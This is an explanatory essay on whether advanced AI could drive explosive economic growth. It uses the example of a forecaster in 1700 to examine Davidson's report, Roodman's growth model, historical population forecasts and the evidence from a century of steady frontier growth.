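# Why an economist in 1700 would have missed the Industrial Revolution, and what that says about forecasts of AI-driven growth

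## The argument and the two growth records behind it

The Industrial Revolution, the change from hand work to machine production that began in Britain in the eighteenth century, separates a period of slow economic growth from one of much faster growth. Until about 1700, the world economy took hundreds of years to double in size. By 1900 it was doubling every 20 to 30 years, and it has roughly kept that pace since. Some researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) could bring another acceleration on that scale, but most economists who forecast growth to 2100 use models that don't allow for one.

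Tom Davidson's report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) argues that anyone in 1700 who extended past growth into the future would have missed the Industrial Revolution, so a century of steady growth is poor grounds for ruling out an acceleration now. Davidson wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know whether economics gave good reason to dismiss his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate that AI would probably transform the world economy by 2100.

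### Two records of growth

Gross world product, or GWP, is the total value of what the world economy produces in a year. Davidson (2021) explains in a shorter companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, that GWP also equals world population multiplied by average income. GWP can therefore grow through population or through income per person, and at low rates the two growth rates roughly add. If population grows by 1% a year and income per person by 2%, GWP grows by about 3%. Before about 1700, most GWP growth came from population. A new farming technique let more people live but did little to make each of them richer.

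Growth is steady, or exponential, when its percentage rate stays the same, so output always takes the same time to double. Growth accelerates (economists call this super-exponential growth) when the rate itself rises. In an example from the glossary of Davidson's report, the rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so an economy growing at 1% today grows at 2% once it has doubled and at 4% once it has doubled again. On a graph with a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line and accelerating growth curves upwards.

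Most forecasters use a record that shows nearly steady growth. It tracks GDP per person (a country's yearly output divided by its population) in the richest and most technologically advanced countries, known as the economic frontier. The United States usually stands in for them. US GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with the Great Depression of the 1930s as the only real interruption, and by 2016 it was about 14 times its 1870 level. Economists like this record because they can forecast gross world product (GWP) from it by adding population growth and then catch-up growth, the faster growth open to poorer countries that adopt technology already in use elsewhere.

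The other record covers GWP over the past 10,000 years, and it bends upwards. The early figures are very uncertain. In the series that Davidson uses, growth has passed three thresholds, each ten times the one before:

| GWP growth per year | First passed | Doubling time at that rate | Wait since previous threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 5000 BCE | about 2,300 years | |
| 0.3% | about 1400 | about 230 years | about 6,400 years |
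| 3% | shortly after 1900 | about 23 years | about 500 years |
| 30% | never | under 3 years | |

Davidson calls growth above the last of these rates "explosive growth." It would be about ten times the recent rate. Electrifying British and American factories and homes took 70 years, from 1880 to 1950. Davidson points out that at ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years.

Extending the frontier record to 2100 gives 2% annual growth in income per person, with GWP growing a little faster. Extending the GWP record gives growth of 30% a year within a few decades, roughly what David Roodman's 2020 statistical model of GWP predicts. These forecasts are incompatible, but the two records are fairly consistent as descriptions of the past, and much of the conflict comes from where each one starts. Davidson judged by eye, from GDP per person in the United States, England and France, that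 frontier growth also accelerates if the series begins in 1700. It looks steady if the series begins around 1900. A forecaster who expects steady growth therefore needs to explain why the series should begin in 1900.

### Range, pace and imagination

The economist in 1700 is a composite of several passages in Davidson's report. The passages involve different dates and different errors, and some are stronger than others.

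One objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that no country has come near it. Even China, during its rapid catch-up from 1979 to 2018, averaged only 9.5% a year. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have led people in 1750, who had never seen growth above 0.3%, to rule out 3%, and hypothetical economists in 5000 BCE, who had never seen growth above 0.03%, to rule out 0.3%. (The date 1750 is loose, since growth in his own series first passes 0.3% around 1400, but the argument depends little on the exact date.) The rule that growth stays within its past range failed at each tenfold rise, though it held for most of the generations in between. It is still usable as a first guess, but its failures are strong evidence against treating it as nearly certain. Davidson argues that someone who began by assigning a tiny probability to growth far above the observed range would have found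 history hugely surprising, and should have raised that probability.

In a footnote, Davidson considers the objection that an alert observer might have guessed 3% growth was possible long before it happened, because people had seen populations expand quickly after a plague or on newly opened land. He replies that we have a similar hint today that 30% growth is possible, since mice and bacteria multiply far faster than 30% a year. This seems a weaker hint, because settlers on new land were a working human economy, if a small one, unlike a colony of bacteria.

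Davidson uses the year 1700 to answer an objection about pace. Even if growth can rise tenfold again, a rise to 30% by 2100 would have to be faster than any comparable rise in history. Davidson answers that it would have been a mistake in 1700 to reason that, because the rise from 0.03% to 0.3% took thousands of years, the next tenfold rise would too. He argues that it would likewise be a mistake now to expect a wait of centuries because the last rise took centuries. This argument rests on more assumptions than the one about range, which requires only that growth used to be much slower, a fact not in dispute. The argument about pace requires that the dates of the early thresholds are right and that a pattern drawn from two intervals will continue into a third.

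Davidson's remarks on imagination address a different opponent, someone who accepts that growth jumped in the past but cannot see what could make it jump again. He writes that people in 1600 may not have been able to imagine the industrial processes that later raised growth so much, and that they would have been wrong to rule out a jump for that reason. The companion post uses hypothetical economists from a thousand years ago instead. The logic is sound, but it applies equally to every unimagined change, including all the ones that never happened. Davidson adds that people today can describe mechanisms for much faster growth, chiefly the automation of a very wide range of human work. If that is right, forecasters now are better placed than anyone was in 1600, and they can examine the proposed mechanism directly.

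### The forecasts under attack

Davidson's target is a particular way of forecasting. He reviewed (briefly, by his own account) how economists project world output to 2100, and found that they worked only with data from after 1900, often only from after 1950. In the statistical studies, growth in any period follows a simple equation:

g = μ + u

Here μ is a fixed long-run average and u is a fluctuation that averages out to zero. Growth can differ from μ for years, but it eventually returns to it. Two such studies estimate that growth to 2100 will average about 2% a year, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. On these estimates, growth of 30% is more than 25 standard deviations above the mean, so its probability is effectively zero.

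The near-zero probability comes from the form of the equation. Since μ is constant, growth can become explosive only if μ has always been enormous and u has happened to cancel it for all this time. Even if a forecaster fitted the equation to 10,000 years of accelerating growth, it would still give a constant average. Davidson grants that a fixed average is defensible for someone who looks only at growth since 1900. He also suspects that a version with a term for acceleration, estimated from the same modern data, would still make explosive growth improbable, though less extremely so.

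Other economists use growth models, which Davidson takes to be the most respected of the methods, and these have a similar limit. In the basic version he sets out, output is

Y = A K^α L^β

where K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and the exponents α and β govern how much output an extra unit of capital or labour brings. The forecaster takes L from United Nations population projections, lets K build up through saving, and has A grow at its average rate since 1900. Income per person then typically grows at 1% to 3% a year. Because the forecaster has fixed the pace of technology beforehand, the exercise cannot test whether that pace might change.

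Experts who give their own judgement can allow for a break in the trend, and Davidson regards their scepticism as the most compelling evidence on the other side. He cites a survey by Christensen and co-authors (2018) of thirteen experts nominated by their peers, including three of the ten top-ranked economists in any field. The experts gave percentile estimates for average growth in world income per person to 2100. Their combined forecast had a mean of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. No expert's 90th percentile was above 6%.

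Davidson has several reservations about the survey. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The survey team showed them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but not the longer acceleration. The team also did not mention advanced AI and gave the experts no chance to comment on outcomes they thought less than 10% likely.

The experts were forecasting average growth over most of a century, and a late burst of growth raises that average less than one might expect. Seventy years at 2% followed by ten years at 30% average about 5% a year, which is less than three standard deviations above the experts' mean. On their combined forecast, that is still very unlikely, with a chance of roughly 3 in 1,000. But it is far more likely than a result 25 standard deviations above the mean, which would require growth to average 30% all the way to 2100. The survey also records only what a small group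 thought in 2018, before most of the AI progress that has made the question pressing.

### Three stories and a modest conclusion

Davidson sorts the possible attitudes into three "stories". The standard story covers forecasts that extend the steady growth since about 1900, from those in which growth slows a good deal to those in which it reaches 4% a year. The explosive growth story extends the rise in GWP growth over the past 10,000 years and reaches 30% a year before 2100. The ignorance story is that we do not know why growth rose before, or why it has since been steady at the frontier, so we cannot rule out another rise.

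The example of the economist in 1700 supports only the ignorance story. Someone who distrusts every explanation of past growth has no more reason to expect explosive growth than to rule it out, and Davidson accepts this. Based on the two records alone, he would lean towards the standard story for the near future, because its data are more recent and more reliable, and give the explosive growth story more weight over longer horizons. He concludes from the records that nobody should confidently rule out explosive growth by 2100 or confidently expect it.

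His probabilities go further than that because they also rest on growth theory and forecasts of AI. In the main text he gives explosive growth by 2100 a probability of more than 10%, based on a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. In an appendix he puts his own estimate at about 30%, and adds that on a different day he might have said 15% or 60%. He thinks growth is more likely to slow down, and gives that a probability of about 40%.

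In the appendix, he derives the 30% from three estimates. He starts with a 45% chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any task a top-quality human worker could do remotely, based on AI forecasts available in 2021. He then puts the chance that such AI would tend to produce explosive growth at 80%. He bases this mainly on theories in which growth accelerated as long as more output meant more people, and stopped accelerating once richer families began to have fewer children. Finally, he allows a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck prevents explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also treats essential human work as a possible bottleneck. Multiplying 0.45 by 0.80 and 0.75 gives 27%.

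Davidson uses the argument about past forecasters directly in only one part of this sum. If no such AI arrives, he still allows a 2% chance of explosive growth from some other cause, partly because economists in 1600 would have been unlikely to foresee what later caused growth to speed up. He thinks 5% to 10% would also be reasonable. Since he gives the case without such AI a weight of 55%, the 2% adds about one percentage point to the total. The argument's indirect contribution is larger, because it answers the objection that 30% growth is too far outside experience to deserve any serious probability.

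## What a forecaster in 1700 could have predicted

In the late seventeenth century, people made long-range forecasts of population, not output, since nobody yet kept regular accounts of national output. Most growth in output then came from population growth, so these forecasts give a fair idea of what a careful person of the time expected.

### Two forecasts from the time

In 1682, the physician and surveyor William Petty forecast the growth of London and of England in *Essays on Mankind and Political Arithmetic*. He had no census, so he used London's published lists of burials. Burials had roughly quadrupled since 1605, which meant that London's population doubled about every 40 years, and he put it at 670,000. For England and Wales, he assumed 7.4 million people and ten births for every nine deaths, a compromise between very different local counts. That is growth of 0.28% a year. Petty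 ignored compounding and calculated a doubling time of 360 years, but with compounding it is about 250.

The two trends could not both continue, because by 1842 London would have had 10.7 million of the country's 10.9 million people, leaving almost nobody to farm. Petty concluded that London would stop growing around 1800, at 5.36 million. The census of 1801 counted about a million people there, and the city went on growing. His national forecast for 1802 was closer, at 9.8 million against a census count of 8.9 million, but only because his starting estimate was too high. By 1841 the count was 15.9 million, five million more than he expected.

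Gregory King made the more careful national forecast in a manuscript of 1696, which his friend Charles Davenant drew on in print. According to the University of York's *Gregory King*, he had access to much confidential information, possibly because he was advising the government. He put the population of England and Wales at 5.5 million and its yearly surplus of births over deaths at 20,000. He then subtracted 11,000 a year for plague, war, deaths at sea and emigration, which left growth of 9,000 a year, or 0.16%. He reckoned that the population had taken about 435 years to double and would take about 600 to double again.

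| Year | King's forecast | Census of England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 6.4 million | 8.9 million (1801) |
| 1900 | 7.35 million | 32.5 million (1901) |
| 2300 | 11 million | (passed between 1811 and 1821) |

After two centuries, the population was more than four times what King had forecast, and it reached his figure for 2300 nearly 500 years early. He added roughly the same number of people each century instead of extending the past rate of growth, so his growth rate falls by about half between 1700 and 2300.

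A forecaster in 1700 could reasonably have expected a slowdown. In 1836 the census official John Rickman asked clergy for totals from their old parish registers. In his estimates, given in *The Drive to Measure Population Growth*, the population of England and Wales grew by about 16% in each of the 30-year periods before 1630, but by only 3% from 1630 to 1670 and 5% from 1670 to 1700.

The longest record then in use also showed growth slowing. Petty drew up a table of world population since Noah's Flood, starting with the eight people on the Ark. To have enough people for the Bible's large armies by the right dates, but only 320 million alive in 1682, he had to assume that the population doubled every ten years at first and every 1,200 years by the end. Someone in 1700 who trusted scripture as history would have concluded from this table that growth had been slowing for 4,000 years.

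### Modern methods on early data

Better data would hardly have helped a forecaster in 1700 who used the usual method of assuming constant growth. Even with today's estimates of gross world product up to 1700, they would have predicted growth of 0.3% a year in 1900, when actual growth was close to 3%.

A model that allows for acceleration does better, though not by much. The best known comes from Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Without its random shocks and a small term for depreciation, the model is

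g = sY^B

where g is the growth rate, Y is GWP, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is steady, and if B is above zero, it accelerates. The usual explanation is that more output supports more people, who have more ideas.

Because Y grows at the rate g, the equation implies that 1/g falls by B every year. At 0.3% growth, 1/g is about 333, and at 3% it is about 33, so growth takes 300/B years to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

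The predicted wait depends on B, and the estimate of B depends on how much history the forecaster has seen. Davidson fitted the model to data up to 1600 and got 0.18, which implies a wait of about 1,670 years. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data up to 2019, is 0.55, which implies about 545 years. The actual wait, counting from 1700, was about two centuries.

| Forecast from 0.3% growth in 1700 | Growth in 1900 | Growth reaches 3% |
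|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.30% | never |
| B = 0.18 (data to 1600) | 0.34% | about 3370 |
| B = 0.55 (data to 2019) | 0.45% | about 2245 |
| What happened | close to 3% | shortly after 1900 |

This is only an illustration, and it is very sensitive to the starting rate. With B at 0.55, growth reaches 3% around 2550 if it starts at 0.2%, and around 2000 if it starts at 0.5%. Nobody knows the rate in 1700 that precisely. Roodman uses an error range of 25% either way for figures from that year, and an error of that size in the 1700 figure alone would change average growth over the previous century by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, as much as the rate itself. The starting date matters too. If we count from 1400 instead of 1700, growth took about 500 years to rise to 3%, close to what a B of 0.55 implies. However, this match is not an independent test, because the 0.55 comes from fitting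 the same history.

The full model adds a random shock at every moment, so it gives a range of possible futures instead of a single path. Davidson reports that the model, when fitted to data up to 1600, gives a median date of 2951 for explosive growth. When fitted to data up to 2019, it has output becoming infinite in a median year of 2047, about 900 years earlier. Infinite output is impossible and is a sign that the equation has stopped applying, but in the simple formula growth reaches 30% only about six years before that point.

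Roodman also tested how well the model would have done at the time. He refitted it repeatedly, each time using only the observations before a given date, and checked where the next observation fell in the predicted range. Davidson notes that GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions. If the model were right, three such results in a row would happen about one time in a thousand, though a run picked out afterwards is weaker evidence than those odds suggest. Growth since 1960 has been slower than the model predicted. Roodman accepts that the model does not properly account for the Industrial Revolution, even though it is built around acceleration.

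### Gradual acceleration or a step change

The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that population growth had been speeding up for a million years, with the growth rate roughly proportional to population. Slate Star Codex's *1960* describes economic progress through all of human history, plotted the right way, as a nearly perfect straight line towards infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. In Roodman's graph, which builds on Kremer's work, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from the trend.

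Some of that smoothness comes from the scale. Roodman's horizontal axis counts years before 2050 on a logarithmic scale, so the nine thousand years before 1050, which are poorly measured, take up only as much width as the nine centuries from 1050 to 1950.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that history is a sequence of "growth modes", each with a steady growth rate much faster than the last. Hanson models world output as the sum of several parts, each growing at its own steady rate. A tiny, fast-growing part makes no visible difference to the total until it has become large, and then total growth jumps. Suppose 1% of an economy grows at 3% a year and the rest at 0.1%. Overall growth starts at about 0.13% a year, and the fast part takes around 160 years to make up half the total. A forecaster who looked only at the total would miss the fast part for most of that time.

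London in 1682 was a small, fast-growing part of a slow-growing country. Petty noticed that the two growth rates could not both continue, and he assumed that London's would have to fall. He does not seem to have considered that the country's might rise. He had good reason to think the city's growth depended on people moving in. King calculated that more people died in London than were born there, and that it needed 5,000 newcomers a year to grow as it did.

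*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) is the most direct challenge to the view that growth accelerated gradually. Garfinkel reviewed the available data on early growth, including archaeological data that economists had not used, and found very little support for a long, smooth acceleration. A single transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well. Much of the early data is close to guesswork. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better-grounded series are, if anything, slightly at odds with smooth acceleration.

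Roodman's series has a similar weakness. For most dates before 1500 he had population estimates but no income estimates, so he filled in income per person by assuming it rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows average income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. To test whether errors in the early data would matter, he scaled all the early figures down and then all of them up, changing the oldest figures most. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This suggests that a bias shared by all the early figures would matter little, but the test is less informative about separate errors that raise one century's figures and lower the next's, which could create or hide an acceleration.

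Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied below Garfinkel's essay. He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since a 1.5-fold error in the population for the year 1 would change the conclusion. But he thought this left gradual acceleration as the better guess, because it is a simpler theory with fewer numbers to adjust, and because growth after 1500, where the data are better, rose over several centuries. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few hundred years would look much the same.

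The data from before 1700 cannot settle this. When Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to world population up to 1700, the exponent ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both zero, which means steady growth, and Davidson's 0.18. In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's investigation and is sympathetic to the acceleration view, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit for it. That seems right, though the fit may be weaker than that for the years before 1500.

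### What the forecaster got wrong

If growth had been accelerating for thousands of years, a forecaster in 1700 would have missed the Industrial Revolution by using too short a record. Forecasters today who start their data in 1900 may be making the same mistake. If growth had instead been flat and then jumped, a longer record would not have helped, because it would have shown no acceleration. In that case, the example shows that extrapolation can fail without warning, but it gives no particular reason to expect growth to rise again.

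Hanson draws a stronger conclusion from the jumps by treating them as a series and extrapolating it. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that, on this view, we should expect slower growth than the smooth model predicts while the current mode lasts, and then possibly a much faster mode. Hanson suggested that output in the next mode might double in a matter of days. But the series contains only a few jumps, and the oldest are the least well measured.

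Even if growth was accelerating, a longer record would not have been enough to predict the Industrial Revolution, since the model fitted to everything up to 1600 still fell far short of the growth that followed. An acceleration can also begin long before it is visible in the record. Roodman simulated an economy in which technology, capital, population and skills all feed into one another, and ran it twice with starting values that differed by about a third of one percent for three of the four inputs. Output stayed low for thousands of years and then took off around 1800 in one run, but never took off in the other. An observer early in either run would have had almost no way to tell which one it was. Roodman picked the starting values to get this result, so it shows only what is possible.

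### The evidence available in 1700

Forecasters in 1700 had some evidence apart from long-run trends, including evidence of how fast a population could grow. Besides the examples of recovery after plagues and settlement on new land, they had Petty's estimate of a natural maximum. Petty thought a population could double in ten years if women had children as often as they could and few people died. Growth of 3% a year was therefore conceivable in 1700, at least for population. Malthus later cited a real case, the United States, where the population was doubling every 25 years, or growing by about 2.8% a year. But the evidence available in 1700 did not suggest that such fast growth could last, or that people would become much richer as it went on. Petty expected the habitable world to be full within 2,000 years.

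There were also some signs that England was getting richer. King estimated that the nation's wealth had grown from £25 million in 1600 to £86 million in 1688, or about 1.4% a year. That was far faster than population growth, though the figures are not adjusted for inflation, which accounted for part of the rise. He projected the series only to 1710.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that productivity in England did not grow between 1250 and 1600, and then began to grow by about 2% a decade. This was almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the change of regime that some economists credit with starting modern growth. On that estimate, productivity had been rising for a century by 1700, but few people could have noticed. The obvious evidence was wages, and plagues had also changed wages by killing so many workers. Historians with far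 better data still disagree about when growth began. Slides that Bouscasse and colleagues presented in 2022 list proposed dates that include 1270, some time after 1500, and around 1800.

If a forecaster had somehow known the productivity figures and extended the growth rate of 2% a decade, they would have predicted a rise of about 37% in English productivity between 1700 and 1860. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates, with growth of 5% a decade from 1810, imply a rise of a little under 60%. The forecast would have missed by much less than King's, but it would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution, because much of the faster growth in output came from a change in the structure of the economy, as land became less important to production. These results partly support both sides of the argument about acceleration. Growth in England started from nothing, as the step-change view suggests,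 but then sped up in stages over more than two centuries.

Even with a good theory of growth instead of extrapolation, a forecaster in 1700 would have needed to predict how societies were going to reward inventors. In a 2001 paper, *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model in which people produce ideas and ideas support more people, and fitted it to data going back to 25,000 BCE. In the model, this feedback pushes the economy towards a takeoff, but the timing depends heavily on how much of an invention's value the inventor keeps. Jones found that a rise in this share was the most important single factor in the transition to modern growth.

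Whether explosive growth looks inevitable in Roodman's model depends on where the data start. With data starting in 1 million BCE, early humans have only about a 2% chance of ever reaching explosive growth, and it happened in one of 99 simulated histories. If the data start in 10,000 BCE, around the beginning of farming, explosive growth is virtually certain, but its date still depends on chance.

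## How much a century of steady growth tells us

Forecasters today can look back on more than a century of fast, steady growth at the economic frontier, which nobody could do in 1700. That record is evidence against another acceleration only if it was less likely under views of growth that allow for one than under views that don't.

Three hypotheses cover most of the disagreement. The numbers in this table are made up to show how the inference works, and the priors are what someone might have believed before seeing the twentieth century.

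| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a century without acceleration | Prior × chance | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: growth will not rise again | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| H2: growth accelerates by itself as the economy grows | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| H3: growth rises only if machines can replace human labour | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The last column divides each product by their total, 0.82. H3 gives a steady century a probability of 1 because no machine of the time could replace people across the whole range of work. The steady century therefore counts heavily against automatic acceleration, but it has no bearing on the choice between H1 and H3. H1 was three times as probable as H3 beforehand, and it still is. (A probability of 0.24 for H3 is not a 24% chance of faster growth, since machines may never replace human labour widely enough.)

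One objection is that H3 fits the steady century only because people designed it to. Someone who believed in automatic acceleration and then didn't see it happen could keep the idea by adding a condition that nobody had yet met. A hypothesis adjusted this way should start with a lower prior. If we lower H3's prior to 0.05 and give the difference to H1, H3's posterior is about 0.06 instead of 0.24.

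The history of the theory reduces this penalty but doesn't remove it. Roodman traces the claim that more people make more discoveries to Simon Kuznets in 1960. In 1988 Ronald Lee published a growth model in which population growth slows as technology advances, which can explain why birth rates fell around the world. So economists had reasons unrelated to AI for this part of the theory. But by 1988 most of the century of steady growth had already passed.

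H1 has a similar problem, because economists have struggled to explain why growth should be steady. Davidson found that in most models that try to explain technological progress, growth is steady only if some parameter has exactly the right value. In a simple version of a 1962 model by Marvin Frankel, output depends on capital raised to the power α + γ, where α is capital's direct contribution and γ comes from what people learn as they build it. Growth is steady if the sum is exactly 1, accelerates if it is above 1, and fades if it is below. A century of data can show only that the sum is close to 1.

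Davidson puts about 75% on a different explanation, that steady population growth has kept income growth steady. The United Nations expects population growth to slow, so on this explanation income growth would slow too, unless something like AI offsets the decline. The most plausible form of H1 is then a slowdown rather than another century of 2% growth.

### The evidence against automatic acceleration

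The example's 10% probability of a steady century under H2 needs some support, and world output alone doesn't provide it. Roodman tested his model, a version of H2, against each new observation, and Davidson reports the recent results. GWP was between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the predicted range in 1980, and between the 20th and 30th in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019.

These results are low but not extreme. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, a figure at the 25th percentile is about 80% as likely as one at the median. Four in a row would make H2 about 0.4 times as likely as a hypothesis whose median prediction matched every figure, with the same spread of error. About ten such results would lower that to 0.1. Slow periods also tend to persist, so four low figures in a row are weaker evidence against H2 than four independent ones.

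The record of frontier economies is stronger evidence against the model. When Roodman fitted it to income per person in France, every observation after 1870 was below the predicted median, and most were between the 20th and 35th percentiles. Davidson estimates that frontier growth has been steady for about 120 years, during which frontier output grew 10- to 15-fold. World growth stopped accelerating only around 1970, and world output has since grown 5.4-fold. Acceleration had also paused between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, when output grew only 1.7-fold, and between 1200 and 1400, when output did not grow at all. It resumed after both pauses, but the economy changed much less during them than it has during the current one.

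The frontier growth rate also stayed flat even though rich countries spent a growing share of their income on research, which should have raised it. Opening skilled jobs to women and people of colour should have raised it too, through one-off gains that by one estimate account for 20% to 40% of the growth in US output per person over about 60 years.

A defender of H2 can reply that the theory is about the whole world, and that the frontier might advance in bursts while poorer countries catch up in between. Davidson accepts this is possible but says it would be a surprising coincidence if uneven bursts and catch-up growth added up to a smooth curve. If the gaps between bursts at the frontier can be long and unpredictable, the theory also gives us little basis for predicting when the next one will come. So 0.1 seems fair for a version of H2 that makes definite predictions, though it may be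 too low for a looser one.

### How the forecast depends on the data

Forecasts that extend the long acceleration also depend heavily on the data used. Davidson refitted two models to shorter and shorter spans of history and recorded when each predicted explosive growth.

| Data begin in | Roodman's model: median date | Growth multiplier model: 10% chance by | Growth multiplier model: median date |
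|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2036 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2038 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2037 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2037 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2043 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2059 | 2302 |

Dropping the old data delays the predicted date of explosive growth because the slowdown since 1950 then has more weight. With data starting in 1800, the model's B falls from 0.55 to 0.03, close to zero, the value for steady growth. Davidson warns that Roodman's model fits the series starting in 1300, 1600 and 1800 badly, and that small changes in method could move the dates it predicts from them by decades. The date of 2213 is therefore a poor forecast, but the low B shows that the last two centuries contain little acceleration to extrapolate.

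The date of 2043 has a different weakness. Roodman's model gives a median growth rate of 7.1% for 2020, about twice the actual rate over the preceding 20 years. The model implies that recent growth was slow by chance and should speed up at once.

Davidson built the growth multiplier model to correct this. He divides history into periods in which GWP grew by 60%, and divides each period's growth rate by the previous one's to get a multiplier. If growth went from 2% to 3%, the multiplier is 1.5. To forecast, he multiplies the current growth rate by a past multiplier drawn at random. If growth is 4% and he draws 1.25, growth in the next period is 5%, and GWP takes just under ten years to grow by another 60%. He then draws again for the period after that. The draw favors recent multipliers. One from 1820 is about half as likely to be drawn as one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE is about a quarter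 as likely.

With these settings, the model gives explosive growth a 50% chance by 2093 and a 70% chance by 2200, with about a 15% chance that it never happens. The median is 2084 if all periods have equal weight, and 2274 if 1820 has only 5% of the weight of 2000, which Davidson considers unreasonably low. He doesn't take the exact numbers seriously, and a good reason not to is that the method assumes future changes in growth will resemble past ones. In the past, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time GWP doubled. If something has permanently ended that pattern, the forecast is wrong no matter how the periods are weighted.

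### Why growth may have stopped accelerating

H3 depends on an explanation of why growth once accelerated and then stopped. The explanation starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a machine or a worker's time. An economy that doubles its factories and workers can double its output using the ideas it already has. If its ideas improve as well, output more than doubles. As long as extra output also led to extra people, this created a loop:

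more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas

The link from new ideas to larger populations has reversed in the last century or so, according to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a summary of Roodman's work for general readers.

The reversal is the demographic transition, which began around 1880 in the leading economies. As people grew richer, they had fewer children, so more output now raised incomes instead of population. In Davidson's account, growth then settled at a steady rate because a growing number of researchers roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The timing fits fairly well. Growth in the leading economies levelled off around 1900, soon after their birth rates began to fall. Worldwide, birth rates fell from the 1950s, and the growth rate of gross world product stopped rising around 1970.

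If machines could do any job a person can, the economy could again turn output into labour, by building more machines. New ideas would raise output, some of that output would go into building more machine workers, and those workers would produce more ideas, so the demographic transition would no longer hold growth back.

The best evidence that larger populations produce more ideas comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 paper. Kremer compared five regions cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. By 1500, the regions ranked in exactly the same order by technology as by initial population. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 120. But the sample is tiny, and Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals for farming.

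In *Sure, I Can Make a Bet* (2011) on Cato Unbound, the economic historian Gregory Clark calls the evidence for the theory weak for populations larger than those of remote islands, and asks why China had no industrial revolution by the year 1 or 1000. Part of the answer is that ideas cross borders, so the theory applies to the world as a whole and doesn't predict which country grows first. That makes it harder to refute with examples like China, but also harder to test.

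Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person barely changed. If ideas depend on the number of people, income growth should have slowed too. One answer is that the number of researchers kept rising, as rich countries devoted more of their income to research and countries such as Japan joined the frontier. This can't go on forever, because the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%.

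A rival explanation is that research itself became less productive. Economists often describe this with an equation for the growth rate of technology:

g = X A^(φ−1)

Here A is the level of technology, X is the amount of research, and φ measures how past progress affects new discoveries. If φ is 1, a constant amount of research keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If φ is lower, research has to keep increasing to maintain that rate. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2020) estimated φ at −2.1 from about 80 years of US data, so each time technology doubles, it takes about 8.6 times as much research to keep growth at the same rate. Charles Jones's 2001 model of the last 10,000 years used a φ of 0.5, which requires only 1.4 times as much. If research became as much harder in the twentieth century as Bloom's estimate implies, that alone might have ended the acceleration.

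Davidson replies that in these models, whether growth accelerates depends on whether more output leads to more labour, not on whether φ is 0.5 or about −2. If more output does lead to more labour, growth in Kremer's model accelerates even with φ at −2.1, as long as land accounts for less than about 32% of output. Kremer's high estimate of land's share, a third, is just above that limit. If population instead grows at a constant rate regardless of output, growth is steady for any φ below 1.

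The reply is less convincing for Roodman's more detailed model, which includes capital. In that model, once population no longer depends on output, growth is steady only if a parameter similar to φ is below about −0.67. The estimate from data since 10,000 BCE is 0.2, so growth should have kept accelerating after the demographic transition. Davidson suggests that one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research, may have inflated the long-run estimate, and notes that data since the year 1000 give −1.3. That may be right, but then the demographic transition explains the steady century only if returns to research were also fairly poor. He grants that uncertainty about the cause is reasonable. If diminishing returns were responsible, they might become less steep in future, though we could only hope for that rather than forecast it.

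### How rare large changes are

A sceptic can ignore these theories and count the large changes in growth. In almost every century since farming began, "no large change" was the right forecast. Roodman counts at least two marked accelerations in the last 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two changes in 12,000 years, a period long enough to be sure of including the start of farming, is about one every 6,000 years.

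If changes occur at random at that rate, the chance of going 120 years without one is about 98%, so a century of steady growth is almost no evidence that they have stopped. But the same rate gives only about a 1% chance of another change by 2100, so anyone who dismisses the steady century because large changes are rare should also expect a long wait for the next one.

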